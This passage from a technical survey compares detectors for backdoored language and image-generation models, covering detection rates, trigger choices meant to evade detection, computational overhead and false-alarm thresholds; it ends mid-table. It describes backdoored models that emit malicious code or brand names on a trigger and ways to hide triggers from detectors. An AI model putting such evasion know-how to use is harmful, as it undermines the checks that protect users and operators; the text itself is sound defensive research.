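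UNMASK also identified the correct trigger token in more than 99% of triggered prompts on average. The developers then retrained each model, using 512 benign prompts, to answer prompts containing that token as if it were absent. This cut the attacks' average success rate from 95% to 1%, with almost no change in the quality of ordinary answers.

These results do not come from independent testers. UNMASK's developers include the lead authors of both attacks, and they trained the ShadowMask models themselves.

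### Triggers chosen to avoid detection

An attacker who knows how UNMASK works could choose a common word as the trigger, which would be easier to predict from the rest of the prompt than "sudo". Wang and colleagues retrained the malicious-code backdoor with "please", "given" and "function" as triggers. "Given" occurs in 23% of ordinary coding requests and "function" in 15%, but UNMASK still detected every triggered prompt at a false-positive rate of 5%. One possible reason is that the trigger always came first, and coding requests rarely start with "function".

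A trigger phrase is harder to detect than a single trigger word. When UNMASK masks one word of the phrase, the remaining words help the model guess it, which lowers the masked word's independence. The developers tried three phrases with each of BadDLM's four effects.

| Trigger | Malicious code | Dangerous requests | Hostile opinions | Brand name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sudo ocean" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
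| "ember glacier" | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| "beautiful butterfly gone" | 100% | 93% | 98% | 61% |

The paper's lowest detection rate, 61%, was for the backdoor with the longest trigger phrase and one of the subtlest effects. Detection might be even worse for longer phrases. The tests also leave out triggers made of several words scattered through the prompt, although Zhai and colleagues had shown that BadDLM works with them on 86% to 91% of triggered prompts. Nor do the tests include triggers based on sentence structure, which defeated NaviT2I.

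The third strategy, as in the test of NaviT2I, is to add a training penalty, here for any difference between the first-step predictions with and without the trigger. At a penalty weight of 0.5, the malicious-code backdoor's success rate fell from 82% to 6%, so the penalty largely disabled the backdoor. At 0.3, the trigger's median influence dropped from 4.44 to 0.11, but the paper reports no success rate for any weight between 0 and 0.5. If the backdoor still worked at 0.3 or a slightly lower weight, it would be much harder to detect.

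### The cost on a quiet server and on a busy one

UNMASK's developers timed the check on an H200, a data-centre chip, and compared it with generating a 128-token answer in 128 steps. Batch size is the number of answers the server generates together. For batch size 8, the table gives the average time per answer.

| Backdoored model | Prompt tokens (m) | Check | Generation, batch size 1 | Generation, batch size 8 | Generation time / check time |
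|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, malicious code | 67 | 0.95 s | 5.92 s | 1.82 s | 6.2 / 1.9 |
| Dream-7B, malicious code | 66 | 0.45 s | 2.38 s | 0.99 s | 5.3 / 2.2 |
| LLaDA-8B, brand name | 26 | 0.39 s | 5.71 s | 1.42 s | 14.7 / 3.7 |
| Dream-7B, dangerous requests | 13 | 0.09 s | 2.37 s | 0.69 s | 25.7 / 7.4 |
| LLaDA2.0-mini, ShadowMask | 28 | 0.41 s | 25.86 s | 4.87 s | 62.5 / 11.8 |

Across all the models, generation took 5.3 to 62.5 times as long as the check at batch size 1, but 1.9 to 11.8 times as long at batch size 8. Both maximums come from LLaDA2.0-mini, which generated answers far more slowly than the other models. Without it, the highest ratios are 25.7 and 7.4.

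The number of passes explains why the advantage shrinks. The median coding prompt in the tests has 65 tokens, so the check processes 67 inputs. Generating the answer takes 128 steps, each processing one input. If every input took the same time, generation would take 128 / 67 = 1.9 times as long as the check. The developers measured the same ratio for LLaDA-8B at batch size 8.

The ratio is larger at batch size 1 because generating a single answer leaves much of the chip unused at each step, whereas the check's 67 inputs run together and can fill it. When the server generates eight answers together, the chip has less spare capacity for the check to use (see "How the computational overhead is counted").

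For coding prompts on LLaDA-8B, the check therefore adds 16% to the generation time on a quiet server and 52% on a busy one. It adds much less for short prompts. For a 13-token prompt on Dream-7B, the increase is 4% on a quiet server and 13% on a busy one.

The timings also assume one step per answer token, but a main attraction of diffusion models is that they can fill in several blanks per step. If the same 128-token answer took 32 steps, checking a 65-token prompt would need about twice as many passes as writing the answer. Using fewer steps would not make the check unnecessary, since ShadowMask still worked every time at 32 steps.

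### ConfGuard: monitoring the answer as it appears

A detector for models that write from left to right can add almost no computation if it monitors the generation the user asked for. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) aims for effectiveness and efficiency, nearly the same two goals that a different team set for NaviT2I. Its detector relies on a pattern called sequence lock, in which a backdoored model produces the attacker's text with extremely high confidence in every token.

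The likely cause is repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains the model for three rounds, the model processes the attacker's text 3,000 times but each ordinary answer only three times, so it memorizes the attacker's text. An ordinary answer usually has points where several words would fit, and the model's confidence drops there.

ConfGuard counts consecutive output tokens with a probability above 0.99. Any token with a lower probability resets the count. If the count reaches ten, ConfGuard stops generation and flags the prompt. It needs only the probability of each chosen token, which many commercial services provide, so a customer can use it without access to the model's weights.

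Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first released a longer version of the paper, which covers three models and three sets of questions. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate, averaged over five attacks.

| Model | SIQA (social situations) | UltraChat (general chat) | CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
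| DeepSeek | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Qwen | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The averages include some bad cases. With one combination of trigger and target text, ConfGuard flagged 60.1% of benign CommonsenseQA prompts on Qwen. Its developers suspect that Qwen was unusually confident because it had already trained on those questions or similar ones. The same could happen with any text a model has memorized, such as a famous quotation or a standard software licence.

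ConfGuard increased average response time on Llama from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds (0.4%) and did not change memory use. But it cannot detect an attack until the model has generated at least ten tokens of the attacker's text. If that text comes at the end of a long answer, the service has already done most of the computation, and the user may already have read part of the answer. UNMASK adds more computation but can reject a prompt before the model generates anything.

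The two methods also miss different attacks. ConfGuard never examines the prompt, so it detected triggers based on sentence structure or a biblical style about as well as single-word triggers. It is weaker when the attacker's text is short or variable. For example, a backdoor that only adds the word "Nike" may not produce ten confident tokens in a row.

ConfGuard does not transfer well to masked diffusion models. The version that UNMASK adapted for them detected at most 7% of triggered prompts in any of the eight BadDLM tests. A decoder that fills in its most confident predictions first leaves the uncertain tokens until the surrounding words make them easier to predict, so even clean answers can contain ten confident tokens in a row. UNMASK therefore had to replace the fixed limit of ten with a threshold calculated from benign prompts.

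## How the computational overhead is counted

The image defences present the same choice as UNMASK and ConfGuard, between more computation and a later verdict, but published overhead figures often obscure it and can seem to conflict. UFID takes 33.0 seconds per prompt in the NaviT2I paper by Zhai and colleagues, and 47.2 seconds in the DAA paper by Wang and colleagues, even though the DAA team used a faster graphics card. The DAA figure is higher mainly because Wang and colleagues generated fifteen images per prompt, while Zhai and colleagues generated four.

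### Passes, seconds and percentages

Researchers report overhead in three units:

- **Denoiser passes** do not depend on the hardware. They only allow comparisons on the same model, because a pass through a larger denoiser takes more computation.
- **Seconds per prompt** are what a user notices, but they depend on the graphics card and the software.
- **A percentage of one generation** removes most of the hardware difference, but changes with the number of denoising steps.

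Zhai and colleagues link the first two units with a formula for each defence on a 50-step model. In the table, T_text is the time for one run of the text encoder, T_pass is the time for one denoiser pass, and T_dec is the time for one run of the image decoder. K is the number of tokens that NaviT2I masks.

| Defence | Time per prompt |
|---|---|
| T2IShield, FTT | T_text + 50 · T_pass |
| T2IShield, CDA | T_text + 50 · T_pass + covariance analysis |
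| UFID | 4 · T_text + 200 · T_pass + 4 · T_dec + image comparison |
| NaviT2I | (K + 1) · (T_text + T_pass) |

Their own timings on an RTX 3090 show how well the number of passes alone approximates these formulas.

| Defence | Passes | Seconds per prompt | Seconds per pass (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, FTT | 50 | 7.445 | 0.149 |
| UFID | 200 | 33.041 | 0.165 |
| NaviT2I | about 7 | 1.242 | 0.177 |

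The last column rises by 19%, whereas it would be constant if passes took up all the time. The formulas help explain the rise. Solving those for FTT and NaviT2I together, with K equal to 6, gives 0.148 seconds for a denoiser pass and 0.029 seconds for a run of the text encoder. The second figure also includes the time NaviT2I spends comparing layer outputs. This leaves about 3.3 of UFID's 33.0 seconds for decoding and comparing four images, or 0.8 seconds per image. Counting only passes therefore slightly understates the overhead of NaviT2I and UFID, but the error is far too small to change the ranking.

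The overhead percentage depends on what counts as one generation. A quarter of UFID's time, or 8.26 seconds, is a reasonable estimate for a complete image. NaviT2I takes 15.0% of that time, slightly less than the 16.7% measured against FTT's time, which excludes decoding. The paper's lowest figure, 7%, probably comes from dividing seven passes by 100 steps instead of 50, since Zhai and colleagues describe both 50 and 100 steps as usual.

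The DAA team uses a similar formula, in which the time is roughly

(images per prompt) × (steps per image) × (time per step) + analysis time

The team's measured times on an RTX 4090 were nearly proportional to the number of passes. FTT took 3.18 seconds for 50 passes, UFID 47.22 seconds for 750, and DAA-I 0.32 seconds for five, which is 0.063 or 0.064 seconds per pass in each case.

The number of passes therefore predicts time well on one machine, but times from different machines are hard to compare. A pass took 0.149 seconds on the RTX 3090 and 0.064 on the RTX 4090. In T2IShield, a generation took 14.0 seconds on an RTX 3080, or about 0.28 seconds per step. That card is only moderately slower than an RTX 3090, so software settings such as numerical precision probably explain much of the gap. Scaled to the RTX 4090, NaviT2I's time would be about 0.53 seconds, compared with the measured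 0.32 for DAA-I and 0.41 for DAA-S.

Counting each step as one pass also hides a possible way to reduce computation. The usual sampling method runs the denoiser both with and without the prompt at each step, so 50 steps take 100 network runs. NaviT2I does not need the runs without the prompt, because all its copies start from the same noise and those runs produce identical activations, which cancel out in the comparison. It could therefore need only seven network runs, or 7% of a generation. The timings suggest that Zhai and colleagues did not skip the runs without the prompt, since their passes took slightly longer than those of T2IShield instead of about half as long.

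### Total cost and added cost

A check's total computation is everything it needs to reach a verdict, and its added computation is the part beyond the generation the user asked for. The added computation can be much smaller than the total, because many checks take their measurements while generating an image that the user wants anyway.

Zhai and colleagues write that the older defences multiply the computation needed for generation by two to five. This range fits a service that runs the check, discards the result and then generates the user's image separately. T2IShield would double the computation, since it generates one image for the check, and UFID, which generates four, would multiply it by five. A service that keeps the checked image avoids the second generation with T2IShield, whose analysis adds only milliseconds. With UFID it saves only one generation, because the user has no use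 for the images from the altered prompts.

By the same reasoning, the early-step checks can add less overhead than reported. If a prompt passes DAA-I, the service can continue the same generation from step five, so the check adds only the 0.27 milliseconds of analysis instead of the reported 0.32 seconds. NaviT2I's run on the original prompt can serve as the first step of the user's image if both use the same starting noise. One of SET's six runs is also an ordinary generation that the service can continue.

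The next table compares the image defences on a 50-step model, using a prompt with six content words (words that are not stopwords). An asterisk marks a figure derived from the method's description rather than reported by its developers or other researchers. The added computation is calculated on the assumption that the service reuses every pass it can.

| Defence | Passes needed for a verdict | Passes added to a benign prompt | Passes spent on a malicious prompt it stops |
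|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMirror | up to 300* | up to 250* | up to 300* |
| UFID, original and four copies | 250* | 200* | 250* |
| T2IShield | 50 | 0* | 50 |
| SET | 30* | 25* | 30* |
| NDDL, steps 16–30 | 30* | 0* | 20–30* |
| Backdoor Sentinel | up to 30* | 0* | 8.3 on average |
| NaviT2I | 7 | 6* | 7 |
| DAA-S | 6 | 0* | 6 |
| DAA-I | 5 | 0* | 5 |
| GrainPS | 0* | 0* | 0* |

Usually, a check during the user's own generation adds little computation for benign prompts but stops malicious ones late, while an early check stops malicious ones sooner but adds passes to every prompt. DAA avoids this trade-off because it uses the user's own generation and finishes within six steps. Backdoor Sentinel nearly avoids it, but needs 30 steps to clear a benign prompt.

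A zero in the third column means that a method needs no extra passes, but it may still take extra time. GrainPS needs no passes, yet its developers report 11.8 seconds per prompt. NDDL may also take extra time that the column doesn't show. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the measurements that Li and colleagues describe require eight matrix decompositions per step, one for each attention head, or 120 over steps 16 to 30. If each took ten milliseconds, they would add 1.2 seconds, about as long as NaviT2I's whole check.

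### When stopping early pays for itself

Compared with generating the whole image, NaviT2I adds six passes for each benign prompt and saves 43 for each malicious prompt it stops. Whether this reduces the total computation depends on the share of prompts that are malicious.

The comparison is easiest with T2IShield, which always takes one full generation. Let N be the number of steps per image and q the share of prompts that NaviT2I flags and the service rejects. Every prompt needs the K masked copies. A prompt that passes then takes N steps, while a flagged one takes only the first. The average cost is

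K + (1 − q) · N + q

This is below T2IShield's N passes when

q > K / (N − 1)

With six content words per prompt and 50 generation steps, NaviT2I must flag more than 6/49, or 12.2%, of all prompts to use less computation than generating every image without screening. If the service cannot reuse the first screening pass for generation, the break-even point rises to 7/50, or 14%.

The next table gives the average number of passes per prompt, assuming that each detector flags all the malicious prompts and no others.

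| Share of malicious prompts | T2IShield | NaviT2I | SET | DAA-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 56.0 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| 1% | 50 | 55.5 | 74.6 | 49.6 |
| 10% | 50 | 51.1 | 70.5 | 45.5 |
| 20% | 50 | 46.2 | 66.0 | 41.0 |
| 50% | 50 | 31.5 | 52.5 | 27.5 |

Half the prompts in most research tests are malicious, which makes early rejection appear to save a lot of computation. In ordinary traffic, where triggers are presumably rare, NaviT2I takes about 11% more computation than T2IShield, so the reason to prefer it is its better accuracy on attacks that change only part of the image. SET takes less computation than T2IShield only when more than 56% of prompts are malicious, so in ordinary traffic it too is worth using only if it is more accurate. DAA-I never takes more computation than T2IShield by this measure.

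The formula uses the share of all prompts that are flagged, including false alarms. A detector that wrongly rejected 13% of benign prompts would therefore seem to save computation even if nobody attacked the model. Lower average computation is an advantage only if the false-positive rate is acceptable. Some services may run a second check on flagged prompts instead of rejecting them, which changes the calculation (see "Thresholds, false alarms and what to do with a flagged prompt").

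### Longer prompts

NaviT2I's overhead is low only for short prompts, because each additional content word requires another pass. The other checks in the table need the same number of passes for any prompt length, although the amount BlackMirror verifies may change.

| Content tokens | NaviT2I passes | Share of a 50-step generation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (average MS-COCO caption) | 7 | 14% |
| 20 | 21 | 42% |
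| 49 | 50 | 100% |
| 75 | 76 | 152% |

The last row is the worst case for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which accepts 77 tokens including the start and end markers. Its overhead is closer to that of generating one and a half images than one, though Zhai and colleagues describe it as comparable to generating one. They consider prompts that produce this worst case unrealistic because ordinary text contains stopwords.

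Captions are a poor guide to typical use, though the objection is fair for the extreme case. A caption is a short sentence about a photograph, whereas people who want a particular picture often add lists of styles, materials and lighting effects, which contain few stopwords. A prompt with 20 content words is plausible, and at that length NaviT2I takes three times as many passes as the caption tests suggest. Newer models with higher token limits also allow much longer prompts. With 100 content words, NaviT2I would need 101 passes, about as many as generating two 50-step images.

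Long prompts don't cause the same problem for DAA. Wang and colleagues divided prompts for the Rickrolling attack into four groups by length, from 3 to 77 tokens. Both variants became more accurate as the prompts grew longer, with F1 and AUROC close to 100% above 60 tokens. They suggest that a trigger must influence the other words more strongly when there are more of them. They tested only one attack this way, so the same may not hold for a backdoor that swaps a single object.

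A deployer could reduce NaviT2I's overhead by masking several words at once and then testing the suspicious group word by word. Masking groups of four would reduce the first round for a 20-word prompt from 21 passes to six. But removing four ordinary words also changes the activations a lot, so a trigger might stand out less. The deployer would have to measure any loss of accuracy before using this shortcut.

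### Models that take fewer steps

The early-step checks save the most when a complete image takes many steps. Guan and colleagues used about 25 steps for Stable Diffusion in their UFID tests, half as many as Zhai and colleagues. Developers can reduce the number much further with distillation, which here means training a copy of a model to reach a similar image in fewer steps. FLUX.1 schnell, released in 2024, needs at most four, and Z-Image-Turbo, from 2025, needs about eight. Many-step models remain in use, and the published example code for Qwen-Image, also from 2025, runs 50 steps.

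| Steps per image | NaviT2I with 6 content words | NaviT2I with 20 content words | UFID, total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% of a generation | 21% | 500 |
| 50 | 14% | 42% | 250 |
| 25 | 28% | 84% | 125 |
| 8 | 88% | 263% | 40 |
| 4 | 175% | 525% | 20 |

On a four-step model, screening even a short prompt with NaviT2I takes more passes than generating the image. By the break-even formula, NaviT2I would have to flag 200% of prompts to save computation compared with T2IShield, which is impossible. For a prompt with 20 content words, NaviT2I takes 21 passes and UFID takes 20.

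The number of passes is a poor guide to time at this point, because image decoding takes a much larger share of the total. At the speeds estimated above for the RTX 3090, a four-step model of the same size would spend about 0.6 seconds on denoising and 0.8 on decoding and comparing each image. UFID's five images would take about 7.2 seconds, compared with 3.7 for NaviT2I's 21 passes. A check that reads attention throughout the generation could finish after 0.6 seconds, half the time NaviT2I needs for a six-word prompt.

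These estimates cover only computational overhead. A detector designed for 50 steps may not work with four. DAA-I and DAA-S each monitor more than four steps, so the deployer would have to choose a new span and threshold. Wang and colleagues tested them with between 10 and 200 steps, and DAA-S gave almost constant results. But with ten steps, DAA-S must still complete six before it can classify a prompt, so it can save at most 40% of the denoising.

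Backdoor Sentinel worked over a wide range of step counts. For BadT2I's invisible-character trigger, Wang and colleagues found an AUROC of 98.3% with 20 steps and between 96.7% and 98.0% with 50 to 500. But even 20 steps is far more than a four-step distilled model uses. Such a model goes from noise to image in a few large jumps, so even a benign prompt may cause the abrupt changes that Backdoor Sentinel treats as suspicious.

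### Waiting time and server capacity

Latency is how long one user waits, and throughput is how many images the service can generate in a given time. A check may have little effect on one and a large effect on the other, so a single figure in seconds can be misleading.

Zhai and colleagues timed one prompt at a time, which measures latency on an otherwise idle GPU. To time UFID in their own paper, Guan and colleagues processed 320 prompts in batches of 64 and divided the total time by the number of prompts, which is closer to measuring throughput. The slight slowdown they report may mean that their four A100 GPUs had spare capacity for the altered copies. On a full server, UFID's additional images would displace other users' images.

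The next table shows estimates of how many benign prompts an RTX 3090 could serve per hour, one after another. The estimates are based on 8.26 seconds for a complete image plus the time each check adds if the service reuses passes wherever possible.

| Defence | Seconds per benign prompt | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.26 | 436 |
| T2IShield, CDA | 8.28 | 435 |
| NaviT2I | 9.3 | 386 |
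| SET | 12.0 | 300 |
| UFID | 41.3 | 87 |

A service that needs ten cards without screening would need about 11 or 12 with NaviT2I, 14 or 15 with SET, and 50 with UFID.

Batching NaviT2I's seven passes or SET's six runs can keep much of this work from adding to the user's wait. A service could also start generating the image during the check and stop if the prompt looks suspicious, so the user would hardly notice the check.

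None of this reduces the amount of computation, so the benefit shrinks as the server fills up. UNMASK's timings show this most clearly, since its advantage over full generation shrank by more than half when the server handled eight answers at once. The image defences need the same test, with both a single prompt and a full server.

### Memory, attention maps and logs

Running seven copies in one batch requires memory for seven sets of intermediate values. NaviT2I must also keep the original prompt's output from each layer at least until it has compared that output with those of the masked copies. A GPU with little memory may have to process the copies in several groups, which reduces the time saved by batching.

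The attention maps are small. DAA uses maps of 16 × 16 values, so a prompt of 77 tokens produces 19,712 numbers per step. At four bytes each, six steps take up less than half a megabyte. Obtaining the maps is a more serious problem, because many programs use fused attention routines, which save time and memory by calculating the output without storing the full map. To read the maps, a service has to use an ordinary routine in the layers it monitors. The published analysis times of a few milliseconds do not include any slowdown this causes. DAA needs the slower routine only for the first few steps, while T2IShield needs it for all 50.

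Backdoor Sentinel has a different storage problem because the auditor needs a log of the predicted noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the log holds 16,384 numbers per step, or about 3.3 megabytes per prompt for 50 steps at four bytes per number. A service with 100,000 prompts a day would produce about 330 gigabytes of logs a day. The detector needs only one number per step, the size of the change from the previous step. The company could store only that number, but the auditor would then have to trust the company's calculation.

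Wang and colleagues suggest processing encrypted logs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that even its operator cannot inspect. The environment would release only the verdict and the suspicious steps, then delete the log. They did not build or time this setup, so their finding of negligible overhead does not cover encryption, transfer or the isolated processing.

### The one-off cost of calibration

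A detector also needs computation before it can check its first prompt. The deployer has to run benign prompts through the model to set a threshold or learn what normal behaviour looks like. The next table shows how long this takes on an RTX 4090, estimated at about 0.064 seconds per pass.

| Set-up | Denoiser passes | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| UFID, default of 20 images | 1,000 | 1 minute |
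| NaviT2I, if the deployer uses 1,000 short prompts | 7,000 | 7 minutes |
| Backdoor Sentinel, 500 complete logs | 25,000 | 27 minutes |
| SET, 1,000 prompts | 30,000 | 32 minutes |
| UFID, 3,000 prompts with 15 images each | 2,250,000 | 39 hours |

The last row matches the DAA team's set-up for UFID if the team generated all 15 images for each of the 3,000 benign prompts used to choose the threshold. Preparing the same detector can therefore take from a minute to more than a day and a half. More benign prompts should give a more reliable threshold, so the fastest set-up is not necessarily the best.

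SET's set-up adds only 0.03 passes per prompt for a service that handles a million prompts. For someone who downloads a model to make 1,000 images, it adds 30 passes per prompt, more than the 25 that SET adds by checking the prompt. Set-up overhead therefore matters most to people who try many models and use each one briefly.

Some detectors move most of this work to their developers. DAA's developers trained 20 backdoored models to choose its settings, which a deployer can try without repeating the work. To test how well the settings transfer, the developers used the Rickrolling attack to plant a backdoor in a text encoder, then moved the encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to version 1.5 and to Realistic Vision, a heavily fine-tuned model. With the settings learned on version 1.4, DAA-I stayed above 80% and DAA-S above 90% on both F1 and AUROC. This is encouraging, but it covers only one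 attack and three closely related models.

A deployer using the other methods may have to repeat the calibration after any change to the model, as with SET from Li and colleagues. Backdoor Sentinel requires separate logs for each guidance scale, so allowing five scales would take 125,000 passes, or more than two hours on the same card. The choice of benign pictures seems to matter less, since Backdoor Sentinel's AUROC stayed at 96.5% or higher when data about faces or dogs replaced the MS-COCO captions.

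### What a comparable measurement needs

The existing papers each provide part of a fair comparison. T2IShield's developers report the generation time with and without their analysis. Zhai and colleagues give a cost formula, state the batch size and repeat the timing three times. The DAA team separates denoising from analysis. To compare all the defences, researchers would have to report the following for each one on the same machine:

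1. the model, image size, number of steps, guidance scale, numerical precision and graphics card;
2. the time for a complete image without any check, including decoding;
3. the added time for a benign prompt, and which passes the service reuses;
4. the time until the service can stop a malicious prompt;
5. the results for short, typical and long prompts;
6. the waiting time for one user and the number of images per hour on a full server;
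7. the highest memory use, including any slower attention routine;
8. the number of benign prompts needed for calibration, the time it takes and the changes that require repeating it.

The third and fourth figures should stay separate, because their average depends on the share of malicious prompts in the test. Deployers can then combine them using the share of prompts the detector flags in their own service.

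## Thresholds, false alarms and what to do with a flagged prompt

The share of prompts that a detector flags affects how much computation it uses and how many honest users it troubles. Published accuracy figures are little help in estimating either, because half of the prompts in the main image tests are malicious. Attacks on a live service are presumably rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

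### What a flag means when attacks are rare

To set NaviT2I's threshold, Zhai and colleagues score a set of benign prompts, fit a bell curve to the scores and place the threshold 1.2 standard deviations above the mean:

threshold = μ + 1.2σ

About 11.5% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the detector should wrongly flag about one benign prompt in nine.

Their results suggest a rate at least that high. On the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole image, NaviT2I had an AUROC of 99.9% but misclassified 8.8% of the prompts. With equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts, the miss rate and the false-positive rate must add up to 17.6%. They cannot both be large, because every missed malicious prompt scores lower than every wrongly flagged benign one, and an AUROC of 99.9% means that only about 0.1% of malicious-benign pairs are ranked in that order. One rate must therefore be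 about 17% and the other below 1%. Because the threshold is so close to the benign average, the 17% is almost certainly the false-positive rate.

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is malicious and the detector catches 95% of those. If π is the share of malicious prompts, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flagged prompts that are malicious = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The next table applies this to 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are malicious.

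| False-positive rate | Malicious prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 95 | 11,489 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

In a test with equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts, about 89% of the flags from the detector in the first row would be correct, but in this service fewer than 1% would be. Lowering the false-positive rate to 5%, the rate used for UNMASK's main results, still leaves about 52 false alarms for every correct flag.

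The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate may be lower. If the model has no backdoor, every flag is a false alarm.

False alarms also complicate repairs. UNMASK nearly always identifies the right token in a triggered prompt, but at a false-positive rate of 5%, about 98% of the tokens it identified in this service would be ordinary words from benign prompts. If a deployer retrained the model on each one, most of the retraining would target backdoors that do not exist. Counting how often each token is identified might help, because a real trigger would recur while false alarms would probably be spread over many words. The UNMASK paper does not test this.

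### Setting the threshold from benign prompts

NaviT2I's rule depends on the scores following a bell curve, but this matters little at a threshold of 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. An exponential distribution has a much longer upper tail, yet 11.1% of its values lie above that threshold, compared with 11.5% for a bell curve. A deployer who wants fewer false alarms has to raise the multiplier, and the shape of the distribution then matters more. At three standard deviations, the false-positive rate would be 0.13% with a bell curve and 1.8% with an exponential distribution, nearly 14 times as high.

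A quantile threshold avoids the assumption by ranking the benign scores. Wang and colleagues set UNMASK's threshold at the ⌈αN⌉-th highest score, where α is the target rate, N is the number of benign prompts, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 prompts and a 5% target, αN is 2.5, so the threshold is the third-highest score.

If a new benign prompt comes from the same source as the other 50, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold if it ranks in the top three, so the expected false-positive rate is 3/51, or 5.9%. Wang and colleagues tested the rule on eight sets of prompts for models without a backdoor and found rates from 5.2% to 7.6%, with an average of 6.3%.

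Those figures are averages over many possible calibration sets, but a deployer has only one. The next table shows how much the true rate can vary with the choice of benign prompts.

| Benign prompts | Threshold | Average false-positive rate | Range in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Third-highest score | 5.9% | 1.7–12.1% |
| 999 | Highest score | 0.1% | 0.005–0.30% |
| 2,995 | Highest score | 0.03% | 0.002–0.10% |
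| 9,999 | Tenth-highest score | 0.1% | 0.05–0.16% |

Setting a threshold that gives a 0.1% false-alarm rate on average therefore takes at least 999 benign prompts. It takes about 3,000 to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.1%, and about 10,000 to get close to that rate without setting the threshold needlessly high. With only 50 prompts, the lowest rate the rule can target is 1/51, or about 2%.

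A deployer can easily collect ten thousand prompts, but it is hard to verify that none contains a trigger. If they came from live traffic in which one prompt in 1,000 was malicious, about ten would contain triggers. The tenth-highest score would then probably belong to a triggered prompt, and the detector would miss most attacks. Public captions are less likely to contain triggers, but they differ from what users write, so the calculated rate may not hold in actual use.

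Setting UFID's threshold at the highest of 20 benign scores should give a false-positive rate of 1/21, or 4.8%, but the BlackMirror paper measured 48.8%. The likely reason is the mismatch between calibration and use described in the section on UFID.

Prompt length can also shift the scores. UNMASK uses the highest score of any token, so a longer prompt is more likely to score highly by chance. Wang and colleagues checked this on coding prompts, using 250 benign ones to set the threshold and another 250 to test it. The false-positive rate was 2.4% for prompts of up to 50 tokens and between 3.9% and 7.0% for longer ones, though it did not rise steadily with length. NaviT2I's score also depends on the highest-scoring word, so the same check would be useful there.

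### Why papers disagree about the same detector

A deployer also needs to know the detection rate, but published results for the same detector and attack can differ widely. Three papers tested NaviT2I on EvilEdit with the trigger "beautiful cat".

| | NaviT2I paper | SET paper | NDDL paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 85.5% | 70.8% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy | 71.7% | 61.2% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion version | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
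| Source of prompts | MS-COCO captions | MS-COCO captions | DiffusionDB, written by users |
| Benign prompts | 500 captions that mention cats | 500 random captions | 1,000, subjects not specified |
| Triggered prompts | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Failed triggers removed | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The gaps are too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the AUROC with 500 prompts of each kind is only one to two percentage points. The model version is also an unlikely cause, because Zhai and colleagues found an AUROC of 84.5% when they repeated their test on version 1.5.

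Removing failed triggers could explain much of the difference between the first two papers. Suppose that a share s of the triggered prompts set off the backdoor and the rest score like benign prompts. The overall AUROC is then

s × (AUROC for working triggers) + (1 − s) × 50%

If the figure for working triggers is 85.5%, the SET paper's 70.8% would correspond to a trigger success rate of about 59%. The success rate can be far lower: *PEPPER* reports that the EvilEdit prompt "a photo of beautiful cat" set off the backdoor every time, but adding the phrase to MS-COCO captions did so in only 2% to 5% of cases. The formula is approximate, because a trigger that fails to change the picture may still disturb the neurons that NaviT2I measures.

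The choice of benign prompts may matter too, since Li and colleagues compared cat prompts with random ones in the SET test.

Neither explanation accounts for the high figure in the NDDL paper, where Li and colleagues do not mention removing failed triggers. T2IShield and UFID also did better on EvilEdit there than in the other two papers, which suggests something about the test made detection easier. The threshold may also have differed. With 11.5% false alarms, even a detector that caught every trigger would be only 94.2% accurate on a balanced test, but Li and colleagues report 94.8% for NaviT2I on EvilEdit and 96.3% on BadT2I. Either the benign scores had a shorter upper tail than a bell curve or the team used a higher multiplier.

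NaviT2I beat T2IShield and UFID on EvilEdit in all three papers, so this ranking is more dependable than the figures. A deployer who needs an actual detection rate has to measure it with a planted backdoor and prompts like those the service receives.

### Refusing the prompt

The simplest response to a flag is to refuse the prompt. At a false-positive rate of 11.5%, a service that receives 100,000 prompts a day would refuse about 11,500 harmless ones. If false alarms were independent, a user who sent ten harmless prompts would have a 71% chance of at least one refusal. That chance would be 40% at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 1% at a rate of 0.1%.

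Even when a refused prompt does contain a trigger, the user may have typed it by chance. Refusal then protects them from the attacker's image but leaves them without the picture they wanted. A service that can tolerate few refusals therefore has to accept more missed attacks or do something other than refuse flagged prompts.

### Adding a slower second check

A service can run a cheap check on every prompt and a slower one only on those the cheap check flags, refusing a prompt only if both checks flag it. Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the two checks, d₁ and d₂ their detection rates, and f₁ and f₂ their false-positive rates. The expected cost per prompt is

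c₁ + (πd₁ + (1 − π)f₁) × c₂

When attacks are rare, the average overhead per prompt is close to c₁ + f₁c₂, so most of the second check's overhead comes from the first check's false alarms. If the two checks make independent errors, the combined detection rate is d₁d₂ and the combined false-positive rate is f₁f₂.

For a short prompt, NaviT2I adds six denoiser passes and BlackMirror adds up to 250. BlackMirror's developers report a detection rate of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 15.1%. The example calculation again assumes that one prompt in 1,000 is malicious and that NaviT2I detects 95% of malicious prompts.

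| NaviT2I's false-positive rate | Passes added per prompt | Combined false-positive rate | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
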